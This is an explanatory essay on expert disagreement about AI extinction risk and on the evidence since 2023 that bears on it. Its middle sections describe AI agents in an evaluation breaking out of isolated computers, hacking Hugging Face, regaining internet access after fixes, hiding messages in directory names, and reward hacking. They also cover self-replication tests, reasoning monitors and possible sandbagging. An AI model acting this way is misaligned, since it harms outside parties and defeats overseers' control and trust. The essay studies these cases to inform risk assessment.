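The second project, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify evidence that could settle their disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) describes the project. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, who were either AI safety researchers or generalist researchers with extensive knowledge of AI. The project counted as an existential catastrophe either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

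The participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The researchers had also asked them to read Karnofsky's essays on why this might be the most important century.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
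|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The medians moved closer by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't even clear that they moved towards the other side. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.)

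Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited a stronger response to AI from politicians and the public than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to pay attention. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason. The debate may have prompted some of this rethinking, but there is little sign that the sceptics' arguments caused most of it.

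Critics of the earlier Persuasion Tournament suggested that its participants failed to converge because they hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. This project gives some evidence against that explanation. At the end, participants could summarise the other side's best arguments in much the same terms that side used. The sceptics had also spent more than twice as long on the project and heard more from the other side's specialists, but barely changed their estimates.

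Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to convert their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars could usually design a study and look at the result, but people who disagree about the year 2100 can't, so they have to agree on what events before then would show.

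### What each side would change its mind about

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for forecasts of about an hour. All but one of these concerned events by 2030. The table gives the median participant's score for some of them, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried participants |
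|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0 | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
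| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0 | 0 |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 0 | 0 |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, a larger cut than the researchers' own, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the superforecasters' median reached 5%, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%.

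Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new information. Participants might also simply follow their peers. Either way, the answer doesn't identify which findings would matter, because something would first have to persuade the alignment researchers or superforecasters. It does suggest that a result is more likely to change minds if both sides trust whoever reports it.

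Both groups cared about their peers' opinions, but otherwise they cared about different things. The worried participants' most informative questions were mostly about alignment. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment about a 5% chance of being found by 2030. Such a solution would lower the median worried participant's estimate to 2% but wouldn't change the median sceptic's. Many sceptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult and doubted that AI would seek power, so they cared more about lethal technology and real examples of AI acting dangerously.

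Some popular subjects of debate, such as economic growth, made no difference to the median participant on either side. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the risk, or thought growth of 4% wouldn't be very surprising. A finding that scores zero may still matter, because the wording of the question could be at fault. Both sides thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. But the median participant on each side wouldn't have changed their estimate in response to four published demonstrations of this in AI models. One participant explained that such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

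The scores in the table are low partly because people on the same side chose different cruxes. When Rosenberg and colleagues used each person's highest-scoring question, the median score was 5.29% among the worried participants and 9.53% among the sceptics. These scores may be somewhat too high, because picking the highest-scoring of more than 30 hurried answers also picks out some errors that happened to raise the score.

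### Events that would move each side the most

The scores give little weight to very unlikely events, so Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events that would have a large effect on estimates if they happened. The median sceptic saw only about a 0.2% chance of two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people, but such incidents would raise this sceptic's risk estimate to 1.3%. A major war would raise the median worried participant's risk estimate to 40%.

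The median sceptic's estimate would halve, to 0.05%, if corporate AI investment fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less. An enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months would lower it only to 0.09%. The median worried participant's estimate would fall to 9% after such a pause, and to 8% if developers built a useful language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed.

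For a government using the median sceptic's estimates, even incidents in which AI killed many people wouldn't raise the risk above the 4% needed for the ten-year pause. A solution to alignment would lower the risk below 4% on the worried group's median estimates, so it would change the decision of a government using them, even though it ranked only fifth among that group's questions about events by 2030.

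These answers don't show which policies would reduce the risk. Participants seem mostly to have considered everything they would learn from an event, not only what it would cause. For example, strict AI laws might make people safer, but news that governments had passed them could also mean that AI had become frightening enough to require them. Someone whose estimate would rise after that news might still think the laws were a good idea.

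### The best crux for both sides

The institute's value of discrimination measures how much a question can be expected to reduce a disagreement. It first defines the disagreement between two estimates a and b as

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This adds what the first person would gain by adopting the second's estimate, if the second were right, to what the second would gain in the reverse case. The value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

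VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if c + P(not c) × D if not c]

If two people disagree about P(c), the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means the two people should expect to disagree more.

In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning the answer would almost eliminate their disagreement, so the question scores 99.3% of the maximum under the formula.

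Research on a question can be expected to bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about what it will probably find. If Alice and Bob gave the growth the same chance, each one's estimate would on average stay where it is, and so would the difference between them. If their disagreement shrank after one answer, it would have to grow after the other.

The best shared crux was whether a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test environment. For the pair of opponents with the median score, knowing the answer would reduce the expected gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

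If evaluators found these abilities, the sceptics would have the kind of real demonstration they said theory alone couldn't provide, and their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If years passed without such a finding, the worried group's median would fall by about two percentage points. In percentage points, reassuring results would therefore narrow the gap between the two groups more than alarming ones would.

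A single verdict may also hide which abilities an AI has. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought that one of the criteria was much harder than the others for AI models that need specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. If so, an AI could have most of the abilities that worry people and still fail the test. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting each ability separately.

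### How much the answers depend on haste

Participants answered two slightly different versions of the evaluators question, which makes it a useful check on the forecasts. The median worried participant gave the finding a 40% chance in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one. The median sceptic gave it 1% both times, but would have raised their estimate of existential catastrophe to 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. The sceptics' median score for the question was 0.05% in the short version and 0.90% in the long one, an eighteenfold difference that is more than enough to rearrange the whole ranking.

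Two versions of the question about increasingly deadly AI incidents shifted estimates in opposite directions. The median estimate among worried participants was initially 25%. If such incidents happened, it would be 37% according to answers to the ten-minute version and 17% according to answers to the hour-long one. Either answer could be reasonable, because deadly incidents would show that AI was dangerous but might also lead governments to act. The questions may have differed in ways that matter, and the same people may not have answered both. But a funder who had only the ten-minute answers could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

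In both projects, sceptics responded more to concrete harm and worried experts more to alignment. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the 11 experts came from its list of candidates. New participants might have answered differently.

People making these forecasts are also predicting their own reactions. Nobody yet knows whether someone who says a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% will raise it that much. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030, when many of the questions will have answers.

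### The disagreements that would remain

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce their disagreement much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. But even if Alice and Bob disagree a lot, one question could settle almost everything if their whole dispute is about whether a particular event will happen by 2030. The more likely reason the cruxes are weak is that sceptics and worried experts mainly disagree about later events and how to interpret them.

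Both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 somebody would build AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median worried participant at 88%. Evidence that such AI is coming this century would therefore do little to settle their dispute.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four deeper disagreements:

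- how soon AI will be far better than humans in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human would still be difficult for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The largest measured difference was over when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Many sceptics expected a long delay between AI that can do most intellectual work and AI that controls what happens. They said that some tasks would still need people and that AI would need physical abilities. Evidence about robotics, or about how quickly companies give AI control over important decisions, could bear on this disagreement more directly than another test of AI's reasoning.

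Part of the four-century difference could come from how people interpreted the question. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that faithfully served their interests. Two people who expect the same events could give different dates if they disagree about whether that counts.

The groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The sceptics spread the danger over a much longer period. The groups may still disagree about extinction this century, because this question covered a wider range of outcomes as well as more time.

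The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the dispute about this century. When asked how likely AI was to kill over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median worried participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%. The sceptics' figure was ten times their initial estimate for an existential catastrophe, but the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was wider than it had been for that question.

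The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so extinction within a few decades would require many unlikely events. The worried participants started from the extinctions that more intelligent species have caused. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. The institute suggests that professional training or personality might explain this difference, but testing this would take far more than 22 participants.

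## What research on the disputed points has shown so far

The sceptics in the 2023 project said real demonstrations of dangerous AI would worry them more, and the worried participants said progress on alignment would reassure them. Since then, researchers have tested AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated a serious case of misbehaviour and studied whether AI could physically kill everyone. They have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

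### Tests of dangerous abilities

The question most likely to shift both groups' views was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found this, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without such a finding.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated five models on the abilities they would need to replicate themselves. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 families of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families,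 and on the hardest versions of nine. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat.

Allowing ten attempts makes success look more reliable than it is. If every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts means that each attempt has a chance of under 7%. An AI that had to get four such steps right the first time would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. In practice, an AI could repeat a failed step as long as nobody noticed, so the danger depends heavily on how closely people are watching.

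Those models were from early 2025. In July 2026, newer ones did part of this outside any test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company was evaluating for hacking skill got out of their isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of it.

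The incident only partly matches the crux. The agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) acquired resources, including passwords, control of outside servers and administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters. They copied evaluation data, but OpenAI doesn't describe them copying their own weights. They also found a new way onto the internet after engineers had rebuilt the software they had been exploiting, which is some evidence that they could resist control. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the runs and quarantined the main model's weights, and nothing in its account suggests that any agent kept running elsewhere.

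The worried group would be most reassured if each new generation of models kept failing to replicate, even with safeguards switched off and every chance to succeed. Tests with safeguards on would be weaker evidence, because the disagreement is about what AI is able to do. Even with safeguards off, a failure is good evidence only if the model was trying to succeed. OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how their evaluation would be scored, and a model that can do that could in principle also do badly on purpose.

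### The Hugging Face incident and the written criteria

One of the conditional trees questions asks whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AIs after it seeks power. McCaslin and colleagues list seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as seeking power.

| Behaviour listed in the question | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Obtains a large amount of computing power | Agents took over outside servers and pooled the computing power of separate runs; OpenAI gives no total |
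| Opens or takes control of a bank account or crypto wallet | Nothing |
| Tries to manipulate people into acting for it | An agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner for access; another rejected the idea |
| Infiltrates the controls of infrastructure or a factory | Computer infrastructure only |
| Acquires, seizes or interferes with weapons | Nothing |
| Spreads itself, or gets round attempts to curb it | Agents regained internet access after engineers rebuilt the software |
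| Hacks or launches cyberattacks | Yes, at OpenAI and Hugging Face |

The hacking alone seems to meet this part. The AI must also have cost at least $5 million to develop. OpenAI doesn't give a cost, but the threshold is low. McCaslin and colleagues mention an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, cost $35 million to train. The question's writers would still have to decide whether stopping the runs and quarantining the weights counts as an attempt to "disable or destroy" the model, since a quarantined model can't act but its developer can bring it back.

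A yes answer to the question might not change anyone's estimate much. The question came from an interview with an expert who described conflicts with an AI that force people to shut it down, and forecasters probably pictured something like that when they said how much a yes would change their estimates. A model that breaks into another company's servers to cheat on a test may fit the question's wording without being what they had in mind. Anyone who already thought such an event almost certain by 2050 should also change their estimate little when it happens early, though they should revise their view of how soon something worse could follow.

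Another question, due by 2030, is about deception. It would resolve positively if, for example, one of the top three laboratories investigated something its AI had done and reported that the AI may have deceived its developers, including by concealment. OpenAI investigated the incident and describes cheating, forbidden communication and messages that agents encoded in directory names. OpenAI doesn't call this deception in its summary, and the agents may have used directory names only because they could write to them. The incident therefore fits this question less well than the one about seeking power.

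One interviewee's suggestion fits better than either, though it never became a finished question. It was to watch for when it becomes common for agents trained in "normal" ways to take mild steps towards power or self-preservation, such as interfering with their operators. OpenAI found forbidden communication between agents in ordinary training, but calls the cases rare.

OpenAI's explanation of the incident offers some support to both sides. It attributes the incident mainly to reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to get a higher reward. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents seldom gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and the agents that kept trying longest took the riskiest actions. A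 sceptic can reasonably argue that the fault had an ordinary cause, since the models had been told to hack, got stuck, and looked for the answers.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. This is close to the power-seeking that researchers worried about AI have long predicted. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of the same model behaved in opposite ways when given similar tasks.

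OpenAI reports that, in a test it built afterwards, the instructions and software that surround its public products could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The number of break-ins that remain would still depend on how many agents are running. If one run in ten had led to a break-in, a hundredfold cut would leave one in a thousand, or 100 break-ins in 100,000 runs.

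OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI knew by then what kind of behaviour the monitor had to catch, so the next incident will be a harder test. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but nobody connected such activity to an attack until about seven weeks later. This delay supports the worried group in its disagreement with the sceptics about how well society will respond to dangerous AI.

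These findings come largely from OpenAI, the company whose models misbehaved. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants much deeper access to find the root cause. Outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. They could then do ablation tests, removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

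An ablation test could change people's views in either direction. If the break-ins stopped once researchers removed the training tasks on which the model had learned to cheat, the sceptics' reading would look right, and developers would know what to fix. If agents kept gathering passwords and access without that training, it would be much harder to blame the incident on one company's methods.

### Alignment

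Good news about alignment would mainly lower the worried group's estimates, which would fall sharply if experts accepted a theoretical solution. The evidence from 2026 concerns the more modest question of whether developers can get today's agents to stay within their instructions.

OpenAI reports that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the model behind the incident. Severe cases of forbidden communication also became more common as the run went on. The training reinforced the searching and probing, so it was teaching the model to cheat while making it more capable.

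OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. If models then cheated less on unfamiliar tasks, and this result was repeated over several generations of more capable models, the worried group would have a good reason to lower its estimates. Less cheating on the tasks used for this training would show little, since models could learn to behave on those tasks alone.

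Developers' own risk ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each describes a particular model under particular safeguards, often in terms of what the model can do. For instance, OpenAI says its Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities" and requires closer monitoring of them, but that doesn't show whether the models would try to misuse those capabilities. Low ratings don't settle much either. Hubinger already considers the risk from current models low, so more low ratings would reassure him only if he thought they would carry over to superintelligence.

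Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work on alignment, and there is evidence that these systems are becoming useful researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of decisions made by people and by its Claude models in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Alignment is hard to check, because an AI that shares its developers' goals and one that only pretends to may pass the same tests. A high score on an alignment benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of an automated researcher's success than a method that still works when someone else tests it on a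 new model.

The question that mattered most to the worried experts suggests they would want more evidence than any single laboratory's report could provide. The question is whether, by 2070, there will still be no AI that is both capable and aligned. To count as aligned, an AI must do well on all the leading alignment tests, and safety researchers must also believe the results. In a representative survey of leading researchers, the median respondent must be at least 75% confident that the system is truly aligned and not deceiving them, and fewer than 10% of respondents may be less than 50% confident.

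### Whether AI could kill everyone

Many sceptics think that killing every human would be extremely difficult even for a very capable AI. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined this claim in a 2025 study. They assumed that an AI was trying to cause extinction and asked only whether it could succeed. They initially hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

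Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarises its results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not irradiate all farmland or raise as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles.

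The researchers did consider two routes plausible. One was engineered disease, although the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The other was manufacturing gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

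Neither route would be easy. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, 160 times the limit of 5,000 that the Persuasion Tournament used to define extinction. Making the gases would require a large chemical industry that international monitors didn't notice. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep operating after society had collapsed.

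The study describes two possible routes to extinction that anyone who considered it physically impossible would need to rebut. Anyone who assumed that a nuclear war started by AI would kill everyone should lower that part of their estimate. The study doesn't give a probability for any of the four requirements, so it can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better figure. It also covers only three kinds of threat, and a superintelligence might find others.

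The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND considered the wrong kind of conflict. It argues that an AI that had already taken control of the world could order one part of the population to kill another. Past genocides needed little technology, and an AI whose control was secure could take as long as it liked. This is a good reply to the claim that extinction is too hard to cause, because the obstacles RAND describes are mostly people resisting, hiding or noticing. But the dispute then becomes whether AI could take control in the first place. An AI with secure control would also have no particular reason to finish by 2100, the deadline in most of the forecasts. The objection is therefore a stronger argument that AI could eventually cause extinction than that it could do so this century.

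*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work behind a biological attack. In a randomised trial, 77 novices could use AI models and 76 had only the internet. The tasks were of the kind needed to produce a virus. Four people with AI completed the core set, compared with five without it.

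With nine successes in all on the full set of tasks, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completing it. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 26% less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial used models from mid-2025. The result is a reason to doubt claims that chatbots of that time could turn a beginner into a bioweapons maker, but a larger trial with newer models could overturn it.

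Extinction would require much more than the trial tested. In the conditional trees question on this subject, a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology would consider the next 70 years. For a positive answer, at least 60% of them would have to agree that somebody could deliberately make a pathogen able to threaten extinction, and at least 30% that it would probably cost under $5 million. A trial in which AI turned novices into competent technicians would be evidence about who could make such a pathogen, but it wouldn't show that making one is possible, which many sceptics doubt.

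### How much AI speeds up AI research

The experts on the 2026 panel thought rapid AI progress was much more dangerous than slow progress, so anyone who agrees with them should change their risk estimates in response to evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Sceptics who expect a long delay between clever AI and AI that runs the world would probably change theirs less.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. Full automation of AI research isn't enough for that. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process can fade out. Whether it does depends on three quantities:

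return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms become more efficient divided by the rate at which companies increase their research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. At that value, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress so much harder that companies must double their effort to maintain the pace.

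One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. The next doubling takes twice the research effort, and for better AI to supply that effort by itself, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. If the gain per point is larger, progress speeds up by itself, and if it is smaller, progress slows down unless people keep adding staff and computers.

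Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to that rate. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would then raise research effort by roughly half. Research effort would have to double to reach the threshold, which would require a nearly twelvefold productivity gain over those 16 points.

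The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Research progress also depends on experiments and computing power, not just on engineers' productivity.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with the rate if the other inputs stay the same.

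| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and Anthropic's engineers are four times as productive, self-sustaining acceleration would have begun. With a twofold gain in productivity, it wouldn't have begun on any of these estimates.

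The 9% is also an average over about the last two years, while the condition depends on what the latest improvement adds. If productivity rose by only 50% over the first ten points and the rest of its fourfold gain came over the last six, the recent return would be about 16% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

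*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of disease. The number compares how strongly AI feeds back into research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. An AI developer could pass that threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and could also make rapid progress while still below it. Faster progress on benchmarks is therefore poor evidence by itself that a developer has passed the threshold.

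AI research may not accelerate if laboratories run short of computing power for experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If more AI researchers are of little use without more experiments, gains in AI capability will have a shrinking effect on research. A study of how far labour can replace computing power was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Research may also fail to accelerate if AI becomes very good at optimising benchmarks without producing the larger ideas that research needs.

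Forecasters disagree less about the speed of AI progress than about extinction. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8%. The experts' estimate was 2.5 times the superforecasters', compared with nearly eight times for extinction from AI in the tournament. The participants may have differed, but the comparison suggests that resolving the disagreement about speed would leave much of the disagreement about extinction.

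### What formal results on power-seeking prove

The fear that AI systems will seek power rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can let itself be shut down, or stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. In three quarters of them, the highest reward goes to an outcome that requires staying on, so an agent that maximises its reward will avoid shutdown. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99%. The agent doesn't have to value survival to avoid shutdown, because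 most of the outcomes it could want require staying on.

The theorem extends this to a broad class of idealised decision problems. It assumes an agent that plans perfectly and cares about the distant future, in a world where the options on one side include a copy of those on the other. "Power" here means the ability to reach many outcomes, which need not involve other people.

Applying this result to real AI systems requires three further assumptions. One is that an imperfect system behaves enough like a perfect planner. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) weakened this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that similar tendencies arise in many systems that don't plan perfectly, as long as changing a system's settings can redirect it towards many different outcomes.

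The assumption that the goals an AI gets from training resemble a fair sample of all possible goals is harder to defend, because developers work to prevent this. In the small example, suppose that all four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that training adds 0.5 to the reward for accepting shutdown. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown falls from 75% to 27%. With 99 other outcomes it falls only to 49%, so the same amount of training leaves the agent more likely to avoid shutdown when it has more options. The two sides disagree about how large that bonus is in a real model, which the theorem doesn't show.

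The last assumption is that keeping options open leads to disaster. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and favour choices that give them more choices later, but have no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. An agent can keep its options open by staying switched on in a data centre, without taking over the world.

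### Why sceptics discount long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Such arguments call for caution because differences over each step compound. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six steps, all of which must hold. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, given the ones before it, arrives at about 20%, the worried group's final median. Someone who gives each step 33% arrives at about 0.12%, the sceptics' median. Either figure could seem reasonable for any one step, and nobody can measure the probability of most steps well enough to choose between them.

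Multiplying probabilities can also make a danger look too small. If RAND's four requirements for extinction were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%. But an AI that could secretly win people's help would probably also be good at getting control of factories, so the later requirements would be more likely once it had met the earlier ones. An argument that follows one route may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. The reasons for distrusting long arguments for catastrophe apply equally to long arguments that people will notice the danger in time, agree about it and stop it.

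A theorist would have to predict something that a sceptic doesn't expect in order to change the sceptic's mind. For example, a sceptic might give a 5% chance to the theory that capable AI systems generally seek power. An experimental result might have an 80% chance of occurring if the theory is true. If the sceptic thinks the result would have a 60% chance even if the theory were false, seeing it raises her credence only to about 7%. If she thinks it would have only a 10% chance, her credence rises to about 30%.

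This explains why published demonstrations of power-seeking wouldn't have changed the median participant's estimate in the 2023 project. The Hugging Face incident has a similar weakness as evidence, because it fits both the theory and OpenAI's account that the models had learned to cheat and kept trying.

A better test would separate the two explanations. Before the experiment, a theorist could predict that agents will gather access and computing power even on tasks that require neither, and even if their training never rewarded it. The theorist would also have to say how the rate of this behavior should change as models become more capable, and what rate would show that the theory is wrong. METR, or another group both sides trust, could then test several developers' models. If the agents took only what their tasks required, the worried group would have a reason to lower its estimates.

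## Whether evidence and argument have changed experts' estimates

AI researchers now expect human-level AI about twenty years sooner than they did in 2016, but their estimates of the danger have changed much less. The AI Impacts surveys are the longest record of both, because they put the same questions to a new sample of researchers each time. Portfolio lists the dates in the table. They are the years by which researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The risk figures are medians, with means in brackets, and a dash marks a missing figure.

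| Survey | Even chance of such machines | Years away | "Extremely bad" outcome, if such machines exist | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 5% (14%) | 5% (15.7%) |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% (9%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | – | 10% (18.3%) |

The median answer to the older question stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while the expected time until the machines arrive fell from 45 years to 24. The median answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment doubled in 2024, but the mean has risen by only 2.6 points since 2022. That rise could easily be due to chance, because only 149 people answered the question in 2022.

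Mixing questions with different wording can produce trends that don't exist. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% from a similar question. Placing that figure between two of the 5% results would show a fall and a recovery that didn't happen in the AI Impacts surveys.

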